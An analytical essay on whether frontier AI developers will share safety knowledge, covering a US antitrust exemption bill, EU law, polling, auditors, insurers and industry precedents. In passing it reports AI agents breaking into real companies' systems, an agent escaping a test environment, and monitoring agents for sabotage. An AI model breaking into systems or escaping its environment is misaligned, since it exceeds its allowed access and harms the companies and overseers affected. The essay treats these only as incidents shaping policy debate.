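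The sponsors have presented the bill mainly as a defence against China. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) emphasises espionage and distillation (copying a model by training on its outputs). Google is the only frontier developer among the supporters listed in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026).

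Reports conflict on whether the exemption got into Congress's annual defence bill, which often carries unrelated measures. On 15 September, Claims Journal cited an unnamed person who said that it had. Two days later, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured an exemption earlier in the year, although the headline uses the weaker word "sought". The Congressional Record shows that Schiff and Banks filed their text as an amendment to the Senate's defence bill and that it was "ordered to lie on the table", meaning the Senate had received the amendment but had not adopted it. Perhaps an earlier draft of the bill contained an exemption and the senators later had to try again, but this is a guess.

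The exemption had not become law through the defence bill by 17 November. The bill was still pending that day, when Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged Congress to pass it without measures that could harm the AI chip industry.

### Do developers need an exemption?

Schnabel and Crane, who disclose that they helped shape the bill, make the fullest case for it. Their best argument is that some safety warnings are too urgent to wait for legal analysis. A researcher who finds a flaw that also affects competitors' models may need to contact those companies that day, but a lawyer cannot quickly predict how a court would apply the rule of reason, so the safest advice is to say nothing. New guidance from the agencies would help, but it would not bind private plaintiffs or state governments. The subscribers' lawsuit, filed a few weeks after the article appeared, shows that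 the risk of private lawsuits is real.

Schnabel and Crane also argue that caution has already prevented useful cooperation. The Frontier Model Forum's director testified that its members had been wary of even discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. A company can slow distillation by releasing a new model only to trusted partners at first. But if a competitor sells a similar model to everyone, a Chinese developer can copy that one instead. The companies would have to restrict access together, so Schnabel and Crane want the bill to cover coordinated delays as well as information sharing.

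Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, sees no need for an exemption. He may not be disagreeing with Amodei, who had asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. Lehane was describing cooperation on safety in general, most of which a court would judge under the rule of reason, whereas Amodei wanted competitors to coordinate a slower pace. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing legal routes already offer companies some protection.

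Critics of an exemption within the Trump administration suspect the companies' motives. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, warned that companies asking for new regulations were asking for "barriers to entry", and that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" if they wanted an antitrust exemption too (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. A moat, in business slang, is anything that protects an established company from competitors. If the leading developers all paused, none would lose its place to another, and they could use the time to write safety rules that new companies would struggle to meet.

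This is a strong objection to a joint slowdown but a weak one to sharing safety information. Sharing would help a new company more than an established one, as long as the new company could take part. The administration seems to accept part of this distinction, since it promised in April 2026 to help companies coordinate against distillation.

Some opponents of large technology companies share Ferguson's suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but they also propose a structure for safety talks.

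In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, published the answers of a panel of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would be useful. One said industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred guidance because an agency can change it as the technology changes, whereas Congress might write rules that soon become obsolete. But the same expert thought *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents the agencies from weighing safety against lost competition. If so, guidance could not make a joint slowdown legal, and its supporters would need legislation from Congress.

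The Chamber had asked only about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The panel's answers therefore count against the bill's exemption for delays, but they do not show that the experts would oppose an exemption limited to sharing threat information.

### European competition law

An agreement between American developers can also break European Union law if it affects competition there. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. It allows an exception if the agreement improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. This gives companies more room than American law to argue that a restriction is worthwhile, but developers that covered most of the market would struggle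 to meet the last condition. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the agreement. The Commission did not object to some of their technical cooperation, such as standardising the filler neck for the cleaning fluid. It would probably also accept a common format for AI incident reports but object to a joint delay. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* suggests that the EU's top enforcer thinks competition between developers reduces risk, which would make a joint delay harder to justify.

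### Is the law or commercial interest to blame?

The legal risk and the commercial cost of sharing vary separately, so it helps to compare them for each kind of safety work. The ratings below for American law are judgements.

| What developers might share or do | Legal risk | Commercial reason not to |
|---|---|---|
| Publish an alignment technique | Very low | Strong if it also makes a model more useful |
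| Describe a near miss | Low | Moderate, because it is embarrassing and may reveal research plans |
| Exchange jailbreaks | Low | Weak |
| Act together against distillation | Moderate | Very weak, because it protects every participant's lead |
| Agree to slow development | High | Strong for any company that expects to overtake its competitors |

Distillation is the best test of whether the law matters. Developers lose money when a competitor copies their models this way, so they had a selfish reason to cooperate, yet by the Forum's account they barely discussed it. Fear of antitrust law explains this better than commercial rivalry does. The Forum's members would benefit from an antitrust exemption, which is some reason to doubt the director's account, but the account fits the caution one would expect from company lawyers.

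Antitrust law explains much less about why developers withhold safety techniques and information about accidents. They already publish some of both, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an antitrust exemption. Anthropic cited the risk of speeding up other developers, not antitrust law, as its reason for redacting METR's report. Schnabel and Crane concede that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

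An exemption would lower c but leave m, the lost competitive margin, unchanged. It would therefore encourage sharing most for threat information, which a company loses little by sharing, and least for a valuable technique that the company could already publish legally. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a campaign group that supports the bill, said that with the legal risk gone, companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent".

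## Do the conditions behind earlier sharing hold for frontier AI developers?

An antitrust exemption would remove one obstacle to sharing, but the earlier successes also depended on other conditions. Those conditions hold fairly well for attack reports and accounts of accidents, which developers lose little by sharing. They hold much less well for alignment techniques that also make a model more useful. Developers do not yet face a strong backstop for either.

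### Does one company's accident hurt the others?

Americans have become warier of AI in general. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% of adults think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival.

These polls show that the industry has a poor reputation, but not that accidents caused it. In Gallup's survey, 79% of respondents also expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade. That worry would remain even if developers shared all their attack reports with each other.

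A better test is whether people can tell the companies apart, because one firm's accident should hurt the rest when they can't. For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), Slingshot Strategies asked 1,087 adults open-ended questions in the spring. Most knew too little about the AI companies to distinguish them. But when told that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, had produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, many blamed Musk personally. The question had named him, which probably encouraged this, but few seem to have blamed AI companies in general.

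Brand rankings also show that people distinguish between companies. Axios (2026) published a survey in May that ranked Anthropic 15th and OpenAI 68th among the 100 most visible American brands. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that seven of the ten leading AI brands had lost trust over the year. Trust in xAI fell the most, by 5.5 points, while trust in Google's Gemini rose by six. The Axios survey came out before AI agents broke into real companies' systems that summer, so it can't show how those incidents affected opinion.

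Lawmakers have been quicker to treat the incidents as an industry-wide problem. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes a letter in which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, cited "rogue AI agent swarms" to press for a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess AI systems. They added that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Several developers had disclosed break-ins by then, so the senators had good reason not to single one out.

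Some insurers also treat AI as a single category. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes the spread of standard clauses that exclude AI from ordinary policies, much as insurers became reluctant to cover anything involving chemicals after Bhopal. Investors' reactions are harder to judge because Google, Meta and Microsoft earn most of their money from other products, which makes their share prices a poor measure of how an AI accident affects competitors.

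Spillover harm (s) therefore seems moderate, and it comes more from lawmakers and insurers than from customers. It is probably closer to what airlines face than to what nuclear operators face. But nobody has seen the effect of a deadly AI disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island could cause the industry to contract or even collapse. The mild effect of this year's incidents on some brands does not rule this out, because airlines' share prices suggest that competitors can gain from a small accident but lose from a large one.

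### How credible is the threat of new law?

The threat of legislation can push an industry to act voluntarily, and California, New York and Illinois already have frontier AI safety laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft federal bill published in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The bill would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

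The draft would also pre-empt (override) state laws on AI model development for three years. Brad Carson, head of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said this would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling.

Chemical companies adopted Responsible Care partly to avoid stricter laws, but some AI developers are asking for legislation. In June, OpenAI published a plan to write state laws, including California's and New York's, into federal law (Institute for Security and Technology). In September its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company would support bipartisan proposals on catastrophic risk: "Whatever we can get through" (Claims Journal). OpenAI may want to hold its competitors to the same rules, prevent states from passing stricter ones, or both.

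President Trump is the main obstacle to a federal law. In September he dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a hoax, and Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation". Democrats won both houses in November and will take control in January 2027. Democratic Representative Ted Lieu had proposed a bipartisan committee on AI if his party won the House. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in each house.

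A veto would be unpopular. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% of Americans and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation. In an AP-NORC poll reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. A strong federal law therefore looks possible but far from certain while Trump is in office, and states can keep passing their own laws in the meantime.

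Even a credible threat of legislation may not lead to much sharing. The draft bill would make developers explain their safety work to the public, but the requirements Roll Call describes do not include sharing better techniques with competitors. A company can therefore try to satisfy legislators by hiring auditors and publishing reports while keeping its best methods to itself.

### Could auditors or insurers act as a backstop?

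Nuclear operators take their peers' advice partly because the regulator can close a plant and the insurer can refuse to cover it. AI developers will soon have outside auditors. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to these deadlines:

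| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The controls are meant partly to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That sounds like a response to the summer's break-ins.

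The auditors will have much less power than a nuclear regulator. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). No dated commitment lets an auditor stop a release. Each company also hires its own auditor, so it may be able to replace one that is too critical. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to a similar scheme because nobody checking the developers would lose money by getting the answer wrong.

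Auditors could still do one job that INPO's inspectors do. If one developer warned the others about an attack, each company's auditor could check whether the company had fixed the weakness. The auditors would need to see the warnings, which now circulate privately among members of the Frontier Model Forum. The published commitments do not mention giving auditors this access.

The government has shown that it can stop a model when it wants to. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) recounts how the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable Fable 5, and how the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government later lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. The threat of such intervention is a poor way to encourage sharing, because a developer cannot predict what will trigger it and might fear that admitting a problem would.

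Insurers have a more direct interest in spreading safety knowledge. The Institute for Law & AI compares them with a fire insurer that covers a whole neighbourhood, and so benefits when one fireproof house protects the houses around it. The nuclear industry's mutual insurer, which the operators own, sells policies only to members of INPO. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes a similar arrangement for AI. The law would require developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, and the insurer could inspect its members and fund safety research for all of them. Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

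The insurance market is far from ready for this. Current AI policies cover only small and medium-sized accidents, and Trout puts the most that commercial insurers can cover at about $20 billion. Insurers also disagree about whether they can price AI risk, and some exclude it. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that QBE now covers fines under the European Union's AI Act. It does so only for customers that can show they comply with the act's governance rules, which is a small example of an insurer enforcing a standard. Insurance doesn't guarantee safety, though. Three Mile Island's owner already had liability insurance when the 1979 accident happened, though it came from an ordinary commercial pool and not a mutual.

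### Which safety knowledge is cheap to give away?

A developer loses very little by telling a competitor about a new attack. Customers rarely choose a model because it resists one particular jailbreak, and the attack may stop working within months. A developer also loses little by sharing test results, unless they reveal what an unreleased model can do.

Alignment techniques vary much more in commercial value. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published this method in 2017. Developers have since refined it extensively, and it helped turn models that only continued text into assistants that people would pay for. In 2017 there was hardly a market for such assistants. Bessen and Nuvolari found the same pattern in older industries, where firms shared freely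 until they began to compete for the same customers.

A developer that discovered a comparable method today would have a strong reason to keep it secret. Companies want AI agents that follow instructions through a long task without taking harmful shortcuts, so a method that made agents more trustworthy would also win customers.

Other techniques make models safer without making them more attractive to customers. For example, a program that monitors an agent for signs of sabotage makes the agent more expensive to run, and most customers would not notice the benefit. Because such techniques do little to attract customers, developers give up little competitive advantage by sharing them but also have little incentive to invent them.

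If the industry relies on free sharing, developers will therefore probably invent techniques that improve the product but keep them secret, and they may never invent techniques that only improve safety. Public grants or an insurer could help get these safety-only techniques invented. A promise to share every future technique for free would make developers even less likely to invent them, just as such a promise may have discouraged the carmakers from developing pollution controls.

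### A few American leaders and many other developers

A few American companies build most of the leading models and train them in broadly similar ways. An attack on one company's model may therefore work on another's, so a warning from one company is useful to the others. In this respect, AI in the United States resembles the early nuclear industry more than the chemical industry.

The answer changes if we also consider Chinese developers and companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer that learns of an attack can fix its own online service at once, but not the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and users can remove the safeguards anyway.

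Trout explains why the danger grows with the number of developers, even if all of them mean well. Suppose each of five developers has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe to release. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With 20 developers, it is about 64%. Sharing test results would help, because one developer might notice what another had missed, but only if the developer most likely to be wrong received the results and believed them.

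That developer may be in China. Thomas wants American developers to regulate themselves under government supervision. Foreign firms would have to follow the rules in the United States but would have no vote. He points out that foreign nationals cannot get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests of biological and hacking skills. This is a good reason to keep Chinese companies out of some exchanges, but their accidents could still hurt American developers. Nuclear operators faced a similar problem after Chernobyl, and the World Association of Nuclear Operators took in members from both sides of the Cold War. But unlike American and Chinese AI developers, operators on opposite sides were not competing for customers.

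Earlier cases suggest that these differences matter less for sharing tools that each organisation can install on its own than for peer inspection. Very different organisations could use PhotoDNA for this reason, whereas peer inspection needs much more trust and common ground.

### Can anyone measure whether a model has become safer?

Volvo could count injuries among people who did and didn't wear seat belts, and researchers could add up chemical plants' emissions. Developers can test some AI safety work in a similar way. They can run the same 1,000 known attacks against a model before and after a fix, and if successful attacks fall from 120 to 15, the fix clearly works against those attacks.

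Alignment is much harder to measure, because the main concern is what a model will do in situations that nobody has tested. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about standards for airworthy aircraft. AI capabilities also change so quickly that what a pre-release test needs to cover keeps changing.

Poor measurement does not prevent sharing, as the nuclear operators show. But it makes a shared technique less useful, since a competitor may reasonably refuse to adopt an expensive method without good evidence that it works. Alignment has no equivalent of the accident study that helped spread Volvo's seat belt.

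Insurers have the same problem, because they cannot set a sensible price without knowing how often accidents happen and how much they cost. CSIS therefore proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the system that lets pilots report their mistakes to NASA. It considers this the cheapest of its four recommendations and believes the other three depend on it.

### What supporters and critics make of the precedents

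Lehane has cited the airlines to argue that competitors can work together on safety, saying there are "many instances" of companies trying to help each other. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), who studied aviation and nuclear power in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, take a similar view and think voluntary schemes can make good use of developers' expertise and resources. But they chose two industries where such schemes had already been important to safety, so their study cannot show how often similar schemes fail.

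The airline analogy works well for incidents. An AI engineer who sees an agent escape a test environment is much like a pilot who descends too early. Both know something that could prevent an accident elsewhere, and both may fear admitting it. A neutral body could collect their reports and remove the names. The pilots' system also depends on the regulator's promise not to punish honest mistakes, and CSIS's database would need a similar promise. The analogy is of little use for alignment techniques, because airlines do not give one another valuable inventions.

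Others want an AI equivalent of INPO. Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum could be the start of one but says it has "a very long way to go". He says INPO once forced out a nuclear company's top executives by leaking damning information to the regulator. The Forum has no comparable power over its members.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a government-supervised body modelled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the industry would pay for it and independent technical experts would review models. INPO mostly spreads lessons and relies on peer pressure, while FINRA writes binding rules and punishes firms that break them. Thomas's more detailed version would do some of both. Membership would be compulsory, and independent members would outnumber industry members on the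 board. If the body failed to write a rule the government had asked for, the government could write its own. The part of the plan most like INPO is a standing committee of safety officers from every member company, which could warn the board of new risks.

The body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning lacks this government supervision, so it could begin sooner. But it would have to persuade a reluctant member without being able to threaten it.

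Critics of such bodies, like critics of the antitrust exemption, suspect that the real purpose is to protect established companies, because the leaders would write rules for everyone else. Thomas supports self-regulation but concedes that established developers would have an interest in deciding who counts as a member. This is a serious objection to industry-written rules but a weaker one to sharing, as long as newcomers can take part. The Forum's private exchange, however, is still limited to its members.

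A third view is that the companies compete too intensely for voluntary safety work to succeed. Trout argues that many AI companies are losing money and must grow quickly or lose their investors, so their managers worry more about falling behind than about a rare disaster. The company that moves fastest may also be the one that most underestimates the danger. The aerospace engineers von Hippel described stopped helping their rivals whenever a large contract was coming up, and AI developers may face that pressure almost constantly. But OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models while competing for the same customers, so competition seems to restrict what developers share more than whether they share.

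### Which precedent fits which kind of knowledge?

People on all sides tend to pick one precedent for AI as a whole, but different kinds of safety knowledge resemble different cases.

| AI safety knowledge | Closest precedent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and other attacks | PhotoDNA's lists of known images | A leaked list would help attackers |
| Accounts of models breaking into real systems | INPO's reports on plant events | No inspectors check whether other developers act |
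| Pooled records of near misses | The airlines' data pool | Developers have no common definition of a near miss |
| Guides to managing risk | Responsible Care | Some state laws already cover similar ground |
| Alignment techniques that customers would not notice | Volvo's seat belt | Their benefit is much harder to measure |
| Alignment techniques that improve the product | SawStop's brake | Developers rely more on secrecy than on patents |
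| Agreements on when to release models | The carmakers' 1955 agreement | Developers would delay the risky product, not the safety device |

Volvo let competitors use its three-point seat belt patent for free, and Microsoft made PhotoDNA available at no charge, but SawStop enforced its patents against a competitor. Taken together, these precedents don't show that developers should give away all their alignment techniques or that they will share nothing.

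### A jailbreak and a training method compared

A developer gains by sharing when s × L × Δp + b is greater than m + c. Two items can differ widely under this decision rule. The figures below are hypothetical.

Suppose a developer finds a jailbreak that also works on a competitor's model. The jailbreak could lead to an accident costing $2 billion, of which the developer would bear a tenth. Warning the competitor would cut the chance of the accident by half a percentage point, saving the developer 0.1 × $2 billion × 0.005, or $1 million on average. The competitor's warnings in return are worth another $500,000. The developer loses no sales and spends $300,000 on lawyers and secure handling, so it gains $1.2 million by sharing.

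Now suppose the developer has a training method that makes agents more trustworthy. If the competitor adopted it, the chance of a $20 billion accident would fall by two percentage points. That would prevent an expected $400 million of losses, but with the same s of 10%, the developer would save only $40 million of this. A better reputation would add $10 million. Because the method also attracts customers, sharing it would cost the developer $195 million in lost profits, plus $5 million in other costs. The developer would therefore lose $150 million by sharing, and its share of the damage would have to rise to 47.5% for it to break even.

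The answer changes if a competitor's disaster could destroy the whole industry. A developer worth $500 billion would then gain an expected $500 million from sharing a method that cut the chance of such a disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. Executives who believe their own warnings about catastrophe may have a selfish reason to share even valuable techniques. But a method that makes agents more useful could lead the competitor to deploy more of them or give them riskier work, which would reduce Δp and could make it negative.

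Whether a firm gains by sharing also depends on when it shares. IBM shared its copper process only after it had gained a lead. If the lost profits in the original example fell from $195 million to $40 million as the developer's lead shrank, sharing would cost $45 million and bring in $50 million. The developer would then gain by publishing the method, unless the competitor had already discovered it or had the accident.
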